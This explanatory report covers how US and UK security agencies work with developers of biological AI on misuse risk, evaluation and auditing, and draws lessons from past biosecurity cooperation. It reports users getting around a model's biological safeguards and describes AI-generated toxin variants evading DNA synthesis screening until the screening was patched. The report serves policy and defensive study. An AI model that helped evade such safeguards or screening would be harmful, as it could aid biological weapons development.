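# How Government Security Agencies Work with Developers of Biological AI on Misuse Risk and Auditing

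## Biological AI, its developers and the security agencies concerned

Biological AI is any AI system with substantial capability in biology. Scientists use such systems to predict the shapes of proteins, look for drug candidates, design vaccines and plan experiments. Some of the same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon. Since 2023 the US and UK governments have been trying to find out how much the systems could help, mostly by testing them in cooperation with their developers. The government bodies involved include security agencies (defence, intelligence, nuclear-security, homeland-security and federal investigative bodies) and a civilian testing institute in each country.

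The agencies study weapons programmes and hostile groups, often using classified sources. The developers know what their models can do and sometimes who is using them. How they can work together depends a good deal on the type of model and who made it.

### Two kinds of model

General-purpose models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are large models that handle many subjects, including biology. A student whose yeast culture has stopped growing can describe the problem to any of them and get a list of likely mistakes. Developers also build these models into agents, which use software tools to carry out a series of steps instead of only answering questions.

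Specialised biological models, also called biological design tools, learn mainly from biological data and predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological objects. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence but cannot answer written questions about biology. It learned from the experimentally derived structures of about 200,000 proteins, according to *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study by a committee of the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body.

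In an early and influential paper, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) argued that language models may lower the barriers to misuse by bringing existing knowledge within reach of more people, while biological design tools may raise the ceiling of harm by letting already skilled people do things that nobody could do before. Participants in an expert roundtable drew much the same distinction, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), which concluded that the two effects together complicate the "one-size-fits-all" governance used for other weapons of mass destruction.

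The line has since blurred. Specialised models are hard to operate because the user has to choose the right one, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret the output. General-purpose agents can now do some of this. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI companies, points to evaluations in which agents already managed the first steps of selecting and running several biological tools. It warns that an agent combined with such tools may have capabilities that testers would miss if they examined each part alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a case in which Claude designed new proteins that bound their targets in laboratory tests, a job that used to require a specialised model.

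### Who builds them

Training a leading general-purpose model is so expensive that only a few companies do it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of them keep the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) on their own servers and sell access, so they can read suspicious prompts, close accounts and change the model after release. However, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have released general-purpose models with open weights, which anyone can run or train further. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel stress in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that nobody can recall such a model and that users can remove its safeguards at little cost.

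*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) describes the developers of specialised biological models as mostly academics who work under pressure to publish quickly and often release open weights before peer review. It cites a survey of more than 1,100 models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse.

A separate survey, the Global Risk Index, also covered more than 1,100 tools. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compiled it and picked 57 state-of-the-art tools for closer study. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that each should be reviewed individually. Chan and colleagues add that 61.5% of the tools in the most worrying group were fully open source (eight of the 13, if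 that group is the Red one), and that the survey found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it was to get.

Hanke and colleagues also say that most specialised models pose no substantial risk. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND's Steph Guerra pointed out that drug companies keep many of their tools and data proprietary. Guerra named open tools and data, including those from universities, as the greater concern.

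A closed general-purpose model is hard for a security agency to access but easy to fix. The agency needs the company's consent, because Congress has passed no law giving broad regulatory authority over AI. Once the company agrees, it can provide a version before release and another with the safeguards switched off, then act on what the testers find. One agreement covers a product with hundreds of millions of users.

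By contrast, an agency can download an open specialised model and test it in a classified laboratory without telling the developer. If the results are alarming, there is often little anyone can do, because copies have already spread widely and nobody logs who runs them. The developer may be a doctoral student with no security office and no budget for one, and may also be abroad. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, found that the 57 leading tools came from 24 countries, and noted that many biological tools need so little computing power that export controls on chips, one of the main ways to influence the big AI companies, may not be effective.

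With specialised models, it is more useful to intervene before or after release than at release itself. After release, DNA and RNA suppliers can screen orders and customers. The earlier opportunity is at the funding stage, and Hanke and colleagues argue for a review of risks and benefits before anyone trains the model. Researchers usually build a specialised model for a particular task, so they know at the outset what it should be able to do, whereas worrying abilities in general-purpose models emerge unplanned. Hanke and colleagues concede that their argument is weaker for the broad "foundation" models of biology, whose uses are harder to foresee. Because defence and energy departments fund a lot of biology, early review gives them a role separate from testing.

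### The agencies

No single body in either country is responsible for biological AI. The table sorts the main ones by function.

| Body | What it does | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of War (still the Department of Defense in statute) | Defends the country, protects troops against biological agents, funds research | Biodefence expertise and a funder's influence |
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency, within that department | Counters weapons of mass destruction; helped former Soviet states dismantle theirs | Knowledge of how real programmes worked and where they failed |
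| US Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration | Maintain the nuclear stockpile and work against proliferation, largely through national laboratories such as Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia | Classified computing, scientists with clearances, long practice with weapons secrets |
| US intelligence community | Collects and analyses information on foreign states and groups | Who is trying to build a weapon, and what is holding them back |
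| FBI | Investigates weapons-related crime inside the US | Case histories, and the power to act on a suspect |
| US Department of Homeland Security | Assesses and prepares for threats at home; runs a high-containment biodefence laboratory in Maryland | Laboratory study of threats, forensics |
| CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (civilian) | Tests AI models and develops guidance, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Testing methods and working relations with the companies |
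| UK Ministry of Defence and its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | Defence research, including chemical and biological defence at Porton Down | Specialist laboratories and weapons knowledge |
| MI5, MI6 and GCHQ | Domestic security, foreign intelligence, signals intelligence and cyber security | Threat intelligence, protective security advice |
| Home Office and counter-terrorism police | Policy and investigation for terrorism and serious crime | Cases and enforcement |
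| UK AISI, the AI Security Institute (civilian) | Tests advanced AI models, within the UK science and technology department | Testing methods and working relations with the companies |

The two civilian institutes hold most of the discussions with developers. Both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British institute replaced it with "security", and the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI.

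A White House memorandum of October 2024 set out how the US government then planned to divide the work. According to the National Academies' summary, the civilian institute was to lead voluntary tests of whether leading models could speed up bioweapons development. The Department of Energy was to run a pilot project providing expertise and facilities for classified tests. Energy, Homeland Security and the institute were to write a roadmap for future classified evaluations, in consultation with the Department of Defense. Neither the FBI nor any intelligence agency was assigned a biological task by name, although the phrase "other relevant agencies" left room for them. Their omission is a little odd, because they are the agencies most likely to know who the hostile actors are.

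The TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group, is meant to coordinate the testing. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that CAISI, with the taskforce's support, also test leading specialised models, including non-commercial ones.

### What each side knows

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review that the British government coordinated, said that the real-world effect of AI on biological weapons remained unclear, partly because key evidence was confidential. This included evidence about malicious actors, their technical bottlenecks, and the safety assessments of the models.

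The bottlenecks matter most for testing. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had a trained virologist as its lead scientist. Sandbrink recounts that the virologist failed at one important laboratory step despite having the relevant written protocols, and suggests that tailored advice and troubleshooting might have helped him succeed. Historians have reconstructed the Aum case in public, but much of the equivalent knowledge about state programmes and more recent plots is classified, and a developer without access to it has to guess which questions are worth putting to a model.

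Agencies also lack information that developers have. In September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Anthropic reported that some people had got around its biological safeguards, including those that block users from certain regions. Anthropic called them "working scientists" and did not assert that they intended harm. A company in this position can see accounts and prompts but can't readily find out whether a user works for a weapons programme. An intelligence service might know, but it can't see the prompts. With an open-weight model, neither can see the accounts or prompts.

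The Department of Defense and the Army Research Office helped pay for the 2025 National Academies study, but its committee had no access to classified information and said the report was not meant as a threat assessment.

When agencies and developers do pool what they know, they usually run evaluations, which test what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations are sets of questions. Chan and colleagues report that on one of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, the leading model got 43.8% of specialised laboratory-troubleshooting questions right, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own areas. Other evaluations use red-teaming, in which experts act as adversaries and try to get harmful help from the model.

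An audit is broader than an evaluation. It is a structured outside examination of a model, its safeguards and its developer's claims, and it ends in a finding that someone can act on. In addition to a virology score, an auditor would want to know whether the tested version is the one on sale, whether the safeguards hold up against a determined user, and who has to do what if they don't. In 2023, Sandbrink was already calling for external, independent audits before models are released. Much of what governments and companies have done since is evaluation, though people often call it auditing.

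All of this work involves information hazards, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. A good test for weapons-relevant knowledge is itself hazardous because its questions show which knowledge matters, and a list of the points at which past weapons programmes got stuck is more hazardous still. This is a sound reason for secrecy, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking either alarming or reassuring results. For specialised models, RAND plans a compromise: it will publish summaries on a public website and share the detailed assessments only with trusted government audiences.

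### How serious is the risk?

The central quantity in this debate is uplift: the gain in a person's ability to complete a task with a model, compared with the same person using other resources, such as a search engine. Written out,

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with other resources).

Researchers sometimes give the ratio of the two instead, which can leave a very different impression. If a novice's chance of success rises from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, the ratio is four, which sounds dramatic, but the difference is 3 in 1,000. The baseline also depends on who is making the attempt. Chan and colleagues point out that a state programme may gain little in relative terms because it starts from a high level, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

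Two assessments from 2025 show how far apart careful people can be.

The National Academies committee, which published in March, examined how specialised tools might be used to design agents that could cause an epidemic or pandemic. It considered chatbots only as interfaces to other tools. The committee assessed three applications in order of difficulty. Existing tools could design or redesign simple molecules such as toxins, though the harm would probably be local. They might model a few narrow features related to virulence in existing pathogens, but poor data and the complexity of the biology limited them. No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train a model to do so. It concluded that AI helped most with ideas and designs and did not necessarily make physical production easier.

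Its main recommendation on risk was therefore that the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute adopt an "if-then" strategy. If a certain kind of dataset appeared, they would watch for a certain capability, and if that capability appeared, they would assess the risk. The strategy assumes that there is some time to act and that the data will come before the capability and so give early warning.

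Brent and McKelvey (2025) disagree. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they conclude that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons, and that existing safety assessments might be creating a false sense of security. They examined whether general-purpose models could help someone make a virus that already exists. They questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged that the models gave accurate instructions and guidance. They posted a preprint in June 2025, and RAND published the paper on 31 December.

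Much of the difference between the two comes from their covering different subjects. It could both be true that no design tool can invent a new virus and that a chatbot can explain how to make an existing one. But they also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up at the bench and rarely write down. If lacking it is a major obstacle, accurate instructions don't get a novice very far. The National Academies committee treated physical production as a significant barrier. Brent and McKelvey argue that assessors give tacit knowledge too much weight, and they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

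That is a single case, from chemistry, and they chose it because the man succeeded. Aum Shinrikyo's virologist is a case on the other side. The dialogues also had no comparison group, so they show what a model can explain but can't measure uplift. Sandbrink's division of tacit knowledge into three kinds is more useful. The first is muscle memory, such as how to handle a pipette, which he expected AI assistants to affect little. The second is undocumented tweaks to a protocol that a person could put into words, and the third is knowledge spread across a team with different specialities. He thought assistants could supply a good deal of the last two. On this view, both camps may be right about different parts of the work, and how much each part matters should be measured.

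Evidence from 2026 has shifted both conclusions, in opposite directions. A randomised study of 153 people, which Chan and colleagues summarise, found that access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus, though there were modest gains at intermediate steps. Those models were newer than the ones Brent and McKelvey tested, so the result counts against the stronger reading of their claim, but it doesn't refute that reading because the subjects were novices and the models are already more than a year old. Another study found that novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate on tasks done entirely at a computer as novices with only the internet. Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift exists and is mainly digital.

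The National Academies' report is also less reassuring now. *From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026), a paper with authors at the National Academies, finds that agents, genome-scale models and self-driving laboratories have gone from largely prospective concerns to early demonstrations since the report came out. Researchers have also produced working bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, from genomes that a model wrote with a known phage as its starting point. The statement that no tool can design a virus therefore needs a qualification. The more important claim, about human pathogens, still holds. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a novel human pathogen that researchers then validated in the laboratory. Luhachack and colleagues also still regard building and testing as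 a bottleneck, with automation practical only in selected workflows.

Opinion remains split on how dangerous biological AI is now. Guerra told Axios in August 2026 that capabilities were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". In an overview updated in November, the Congressional Research Service noted that some people play down what AI can currently do in biology, and that a design has to be made and tested before anyone knows whether it works.

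The 2025 assessments have probably aged worst in how they divided the subject. The National Academies committee largely set chatbots aside, while Brent and McKelvey tested little besides chatbots, so neither properly covered a general-purpose agent that runs specialised models. The Frontier Model Forum now wants evaluators to test that combination. To do so, they would need a company's agent, an academic's model and some idea of what a hostile user would try to do with them.

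## Lessons from earlier cooperation between security agencies and biologists

Security agencies and biologists bargained over access, money and secrecy long before biological AI existed. In the 1990s the United States paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. In the 2000s the FBI began reaching out to student bioengineers and hobbyists, and DNA companies began checking their orders for dangerous sequences. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft found that AI could be used to evade those checks, and they spent months fixing the problem confidentially. Most of the difficulties that agencies and AI developers now face came up in at least one of these episodes, but some of the earlier solutions won't work again.

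### Paying the Soviet weapons scientists

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, in breach of a treaty it had signed, and hid much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. When the state collapsed in 1991, tens of thousands of people who had worked on the programme faced unpaid wages or unemployment. American officials worried that Iran or North Korea would hire them.

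The main response was Cooperative Threat Reduction, a programme Congress created in 1991 on the initiative of Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. It began with nuclear weapons and expanded to biology later in the decade. The Department of Defense ran it, and the State and Energy departments ran related programmes. Much of the money for individual scientists went through the International Science and Technology Center, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia opened in Moscow in 1994.

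Former weapons institutes proposed civilian projects, for example on vaccines, and Western scientists reviewed them. If the reviewers approved a project, the centre paid the researchers directly, and the institute let foreign partners in to work with its staff. The United States supplied money, equipment, better locks on the pathogen collections and a way back into international science. In return, it got access to buildings and people it had previously known about mainly through defectors.

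The programme had some solid results, including dismantling the plant at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, which the Soviet Union had built to produce hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime. The contacts also revealed more about the history of the Soviet weapons programme, including its failures. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and found that Stepnogorsk needed years to reproduce an agent that another Soviet plant already made, even though it had that plant's documents and some of its people.

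It is much harder to say whether the payments kept anyone from working for a hostile state. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About 20% said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. But the answers were hypothetical, and the scientists who won grants may already have been better connected and less desperate.

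The US Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress, was more sceptical. It warned in 2000 that the biological projects could sustain Russia's weapons institutes and maintain their scientists' skills. In 2007 it examined the Energy Department's scheme for nuclear and biological weapons scientists. More than half of the people paid under the projects it reviewed had never claimed any weapons experience, and institute officials told the auditors that the money helped them recruit younger staff. The department had been tracking the numbers of scientists paid and jobs created, which were easy to count but were poor measures of the scheme's effect on proliferation.

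Western access was incomplete from the start. The Russian defence ministry never opened its biological institutes to Western visitors, and a parallel attempt by the United States, Britain and Russia to arrange reciprocal visits stalled in the mid-1990s over access to those sites. The cooperation elsewhere lasted as long as the Russian government wanted the help. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the science centre, and the wider threat-reduction agreement lapsed in 2013. Russia later accused US-funded laboratories in Georgia and Ukraine of weapons work. In 2022 it took the accusation about the Ukrainian laboratories to the UN Security Council, which declined to open an investigation.

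The money worked because the Soviet institutes were broke. A grant from a defence agency would buy little access to the models of a leading AI company, which has plenty of money already. An academic who has built a protein-design model on a three-year grant is closer to the institutes' position. A modest sum could pay for a risk assessment of that model that would otherwise not happen, with the agency's scientists taking part. The auditors' warning about skills applies here too, since a government that pays people to probe models for dangerous abilities also trains them to find those abilities.

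Russia was able to end its participation because that participation was voluntary, and an AI company can do the same when no law compels it to open its models. An agency that relies on a voluntary agreement should expect to lose access around the time relations are worst, and should record what it learns while it can.

### The FBI, the artist and the biohackers

The FBI started from a worse position than the Pentagon because many biologists saw it mainly as an organisation that might arrest them.

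In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and senators, and five people died. The FBI looked for the culprit among American biodefence researchers. In 2002 the attorney general publicly called one of them, Steven Hatfill, a "person of interest". He was innocent, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million. That summer another scientist, Bruce Ivins of the Army's infectious disease institute, killed himself as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The FBI concluded that Ivins had acted alone. In 2011 a National Research Council committee reviewed the laboratory work and said the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

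The case of Steve Kurtz was smaller, but it probably did as much damage among people outside official laboratories. Kurtz taught art in Buffalo, New York, and belonged to a collective that made installations about biotechnology. In May 2004 his wife died in her sleep of heart failure. Police who answered his emergency call noticed Petri dishes and laboratory equipment and alerted the FBI, whose agents searched the house in protective suits. The bacteria were common, generally harmless laboratory species, and prosecutors never brought a bioterrorism charge. Instead they charged Kurtz with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained $256 worth of bacteria, and also charged the geneticist who had ordered them for him. A judge dismissed the case against Kurtz in 2008. The geneticist, who was seriously ill, had already pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

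By that time synthetic biology was moving out of specialist laboratories. Student teams were engineering microbes for iGEM, an international competition, and hobbyists were opening community laboratories. The FBI had set up a directorate for weapons of mass destruction in 2006, with a coordinator in each field office. Edward You, an agent who had worked in biotechnology, led an effort to meet the students and hobbyists before anything went wrong. From 2009 the bureau helped sponsor iGEM and sent agents to talk to the teams. In 2012 it invited do-it-yourself biologists from several countries to a meeting in California and paid for many of them to attend.

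The FBI wanted people who would notice something odd and know whom to call. The hobby biologists got safety advice and, perhaps more important, protection against another Kurtz case, because a named agent already knew what they were doing and could explain it to the local police if a neighbour reported a suspicious laboratory.

The outreach seems to have worked on those modest terms. Community laboratories spread without a second prosecution of that kind becoming well known, and the bureau became a familiar presence at meetings where it would once have caused alarm. It is unclear whether the outreach improved security, because there seems to be no public count of the tips it produced or the plots it stopped. Some hobbyists, especially Europeans, disliked the idea of acting as informants for a foreign police force. They had a point about the conflict between outreach and law enforcement, since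 even a sincere outreach agent cannot promise how a colleague or a prosecutor will treat the information he passes on.

The scattered academics who develop specialised biological models resemble the biologists whom the FBI set out to meet. A doctoral student who discovers that a model does something worrying would benefit from having a known contact. But the FBI's method depended on gatherings and premises that agents could visit, such as community laboratories. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home belongs to no community that an agent could get to know.

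For the large AI companies, the Kurtz case is mainly a warning about mistaken suspicion. If a company refers users like Anthropic's "working scientists" to the police because of their prompts, the consequences may take years to undo.

### Synthesis screening and its FBI contact

DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order, so they have a chance to notice when somebody asks for part of a dangerous pathogen or the gene for a toxin. Synthesis screening, the practice of checking both the order and the customer, began before there was any official guidance. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to a handful of firms after 2001. One of them, Blue Heron Biotech, tested software that compared orders with the genomes of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that US law controls. The software ran locally,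 so the company didn't have to send its customers' confidential sequences to an outside database.

The companies had commercial reasons to organise. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison. The law covered any virus with more than 85% of the smallpox sequence, which arguably included the virus used in the vaccine. Synthesis firms feared that an innocent-looking order could make them party to a felony. A federal advisory board recommended repeal in 2006. That June a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. The fragment was harmless, but the story embarrassed the industry.

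Within weeks, seven companies had formed a consortium. According to Epstein and colleagues, the companies hoped to reduce the risk of misuse and to get sensible regulation in place before a disaster led to poorly designed rules. According to *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology, they worked with the FBI on a pilot called the Synthetic Biology Tripwire Initiative, which led in October 2007 to a mechanism for reporting suspicious orders. But the consortium relied on volunteer labour and eventually became inactive.

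Its successor, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), lasted longer. Five firms founded it in November 2009, and IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* claimed that they held about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Their protocol required members to screen every order, have a human expert review anything that matched a pathogen or toxin, check the customer and keep the records for eight years. The expert review was the contentious requirement, because paying reviewers was expensive and the price of DNA was falling. Earlier that year, two large manufacturers had proposed a cheaper automatic check against a fixed list, but they withdrew it after critics said it would catch less than many firms' existing methods.

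The US health department published draft guidance eight days after the consortium's launch and the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, in October 2010. The guidance was voluntary and broadly matched what the consortium already did. A company that could not resolve its doubts about an order was to contact the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. The network of these coordinators also handled the outreach to hobbyists.

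The companies had asked for more than that. During the consultation, some commenters requested a government database of dangerous sequences and a list of approved customers. Officials refused both, saying that nobody could yet compile such a database by objective criteria, and that a customer list would go out of date and force firms to disclose their clients. When the department asked for views again in 2020, companies and scientists repeated the request for a database. In its revised guidance of 2023, the department conceded that one might not yet exist and encouraged industry to keep developing it. Over more than a decade, the firms gave the government a working screening system and received recommended practices and a contact, but not the information they most wanted.

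Neither the FBI nor the industry appears to have published how often companies used the contact, which is a serious gap after so many years. If companies made very few reports, it may be because very few customers were suspicious, because the companies resolved nearly every doubt themselves, or because they refused orders and told no one. These explanations have different implications for policy, and telling them apart would require some record of refusals as well as a count of reports.

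Companies may have under-reported worrying orders. Epstein and colleagues say that going to law enforcement is difficult for a company because its customers expect it to protect their intellectual property. Staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology pointed out in a white paper (NSCEB 2024) that companies had no codified way to alert officials and that the law did not require them to act on a worrying order. A customer refused by one supplier can try another. In 2004 the geneticist George Church had proposed a clearinghouse that would look for related orders across suppliers and contact the police, but the industry's protocols left each company to examine its own orders.

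Companies adopted the screening itself more widely. *J. Craig Venter Institute Policy Group Releases New Report* reports that a 2015 review by two policy researchers at the genomics institute called the guidance reasonably successful, with a large majority of the industry complying voluntarily. Many, but not all, companies outside the consortium also followed it.

Evidence of compliance came mostly from the companies' own statements. In 2024, outsiders examined screening more closely through several tests and surveys. In one test, researchers including Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) placed disguised orders for DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply it. Twelve of these companies belonged to the consortium, which replied that the test was misleading because its members knew that the orders came from prominent MIT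 laboratories and had screened them correctly. That is a fair objection to the headline number, since a supplier should treat a known virologist differently from a stranger, but it doesn't address the worry that a criminal could falsely claim a respectable affiliation. In separate interviews with 18 providers, the interviewers found that screening quality varied between firms, which they attributed to a lack of standardised oversight.

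In 2024 the Biden administration tried to rely less on trust, publishing a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened, and suppliers to report potentially illegitimate purchases. But suppliers could still attest to their own compliance. The Department of Homeland Security was supposed to develop stress tests, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology was to work out how to check conformity, but neither had finished when President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. Another order that May withdrew the framework and called for a replacement within months. In June 2026 Epstein and colleagues reported that none had appeared, and described researchers who no longer knew which rules applied to them.

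Britain issued its own screening guidance in October 2024. It is similar to the American guidance but stricter in some ways, such as asking customers to update their information every 18 months. By then some American suppliers wanted screening to be mandatory. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a DNA provider argued for national standards, oversight and consequences for firms that ignore them. This would serve the provider's commercial interests as well as the public's, because companies that pay for careful screening are at a disadvantage against those that don't.

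AI companies are now in much the same position as DNA synthesis firms were around 2009. A few of them dominate the market, they have written their own safety policies, and they would like the government to tell them what to look for. The experience with DNA synthesis suggests that voluntary practice can spread quickly among such companies, but that official checking can take so long to arrive that an election is held before it starts.

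### Microsoft and the flaw in the screening software

The fourth case is the closest to biological AI, because it concerns what specialised models did to the screening system.

Screening software works largely by comparing DNA orders with known dangerous sequences. Protein-design tools can produce a version of a protein that has a quite different sequence but may fold into a similar shape and do the same job. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann wondered whether the software would recognise such a "paraphrase". They were preparing a case study for an October workshop at the University of Washington, where David Baker ran the institute for protein design. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, says that the three used AI to generate alternative versions of the toxin ricin and sent the sequences to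 four DNA synthesis companies, and that virtually all of the sequences passed screening.

Jake Beal, who worked on screening software at BBN Technologies, part of the defence contractor RTX, saw the same thing when he tested his own product. He ran 10,000 AI-modified versions of a toxin through it, and it caught almost none.

The Microsoft researchers borrowed their procedure from computer security, where someone who finds a new flaw tells the people who can fix it and waits until they have done so before disclosing it publicly. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes ten months of confidential work with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. The researchers acted as the adversary and generated new test sequences, the software makers adjusted their products, and the researchers tested them again. An earlier preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of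 Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, described the joint process, and the full paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much larger trial than the first one with ricin. The trial covered more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and four commercial screening systems, according to Heise online's *Study*. The systems missed thousands of variants. After the patch, the software flagged all but 3%, according to Epstein and colleagues.

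The near-zero figures come from early trials with one or two toxins, and the Paraphrase Project summary says only that the original tools could not reliably detect redesigned sequences, so the results don't show a rise from zero to 97%. The summary also claims the improvement specifically for variants that were more likely to work like the natural protein. Nobody made any of the proteins, so the researchers had to estimate by computer which variants those were. Testing the dangerous ones would have meant making toxins. The National Academies' *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025) describes this as a general problem with biological models, whose output may need laboratory work before anyone knows whether it is accurate or harmful, whereas people can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it.

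Still, the project measured the same weakness before and after a repair, which none of the other cases managed.

#### Who in government knew

The only official named in the public record is Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House National Security Council and later the co-author of the RAND paper with Roger Brent. McKelvey attended the October 2023 workshop. Horvitz told The Tech that McKelvey held up the paper and said, "You probably don't want to distribute this." Horvitz and Wittmann's internal technical report is dated 27 October 2023, so the White House heard about the flaw at about the time they first wrote it up. This account relies on Horvitz's recollection in a single newspaper article.

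Other agencies became involved later. Microsoft says that it consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts on how much to publish, but it doesn't say which agencies or when. The Tech reports that these discussions took weeks and came after the patches were in place. Unnamed policymakers were also among the partners during the repair. It is unclear whether the FBI, Homeland Security or the Department of Defense knew of the flaw before it was patched. If they did not, the agencies that investigate biological attacks were unaware for months that an important safeguard was flawed.

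No agency seems to have done much of the technical work. McKelvey contributed only advice, though it was probably good. The companies and researchers found the flaw, built the tests and wrote the patch. Epstein and colleagues came from Microsoft, two synthesis companies, BBN, the research contractor Battelle and elsewhere, so some of the makers of the software that failed helped write the report on its repair. Involving them was sensible because they were the people who could fix it, but the work fell short of an audit by someone with no stake in the result.

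#### Publishing without handing over the method

The people consulted about publication disagreed. Some wanted full openness so that others could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague to reproduce. This did not surprise Horvitz, because the team had been trying to prevent the wrong people from reproducing the work.

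The solution was to publish the paper and hold back the riskier data and code. The non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) keeps the withheld material in tiers, from low-risk summaries to working software. Researchers who want access state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. An expert committee decides, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. The scheme has rules for releasing material once the risk has faded and for passing it to another trustee if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The company says that, to its knowledge, this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

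This is in some ways a private version of classification. One practical advantage over government classification is that applicants need no security clearance, so a scientist abroad can in principle get the data as easily as one in Maryland. The drawback is that a committee must judge who is trustworthy without the help of an intelligence service, which might know that an applicant is using a false identity or a front company.

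### What carries over to biological AI

In all four cases, the biologists cooperated because the other side had something they needed. The Soviet institutes needed wages, the hobbyists needed someone to vouch for them, and the synthesis firms wanted to avoid another badly drafted law. AI companies have plenty of money and legal advice, but they lack knowledge of hostile actors and of how real programmes failed. Agencies guard that knowledge more closely than anything they offered in the earlier cases, and the synthesis firms waited more than a decade for a far less sensitive list of sequences. An agency that hopes for lasting access to models should probably decide early what it can offer in return.

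Cooperation also needed permanent staff and money. The first synthesis consortium faded because volunteers ran it, whereas Microsoft permanently endowed its data scheme. Government work on checking the synthesis firms stopped when the president changed. Voluntary testing of AI models could stop for similar reasons, since it depends on the companies' continued goodwill and on who holds office.

The most consistent failure was in measurement. The Energy Department counted scientists, the FBI left no public record of what its outreach produced, and nobody can say how many suspicious DNA orders reached a field office. Only the Paraphrase team built a test before the remedy. This is a reason for agencies and developers of biological AI to agree on what would count as success, and who will publish the results, before they begin cooperating, since doing so afterwards is awkward for everyone involved.

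Other parts of the experience don't transfer well to biological AI, especially the physical chokepoint. Synthesis screening works, to the extent that it does, because a design has to become a molecule and a limited number of companies make the molecules. The Paraphrase patch was possible for the same reason, since the team could find the relevant firms and software makers, and each could update its own system. A closed general-purpose model offers a similar chokepoint because its developer controls the servers, but an open-weight model doesn't. The design tools that the Microsoft team used were open-source and remained available throughout, so the repair had to be made at the DNA supplier. Control at the supplier is also weakening as benchtop synthesisers let laboratories make DNA themselves.

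This makes screening more valuable in the short run, because it can catch the output of a model that nobody can withdraw. But screening by synthesis companies can't catch help that doesn't involve a DNA order, such as a chatbot talking a novice through a failed experiment.

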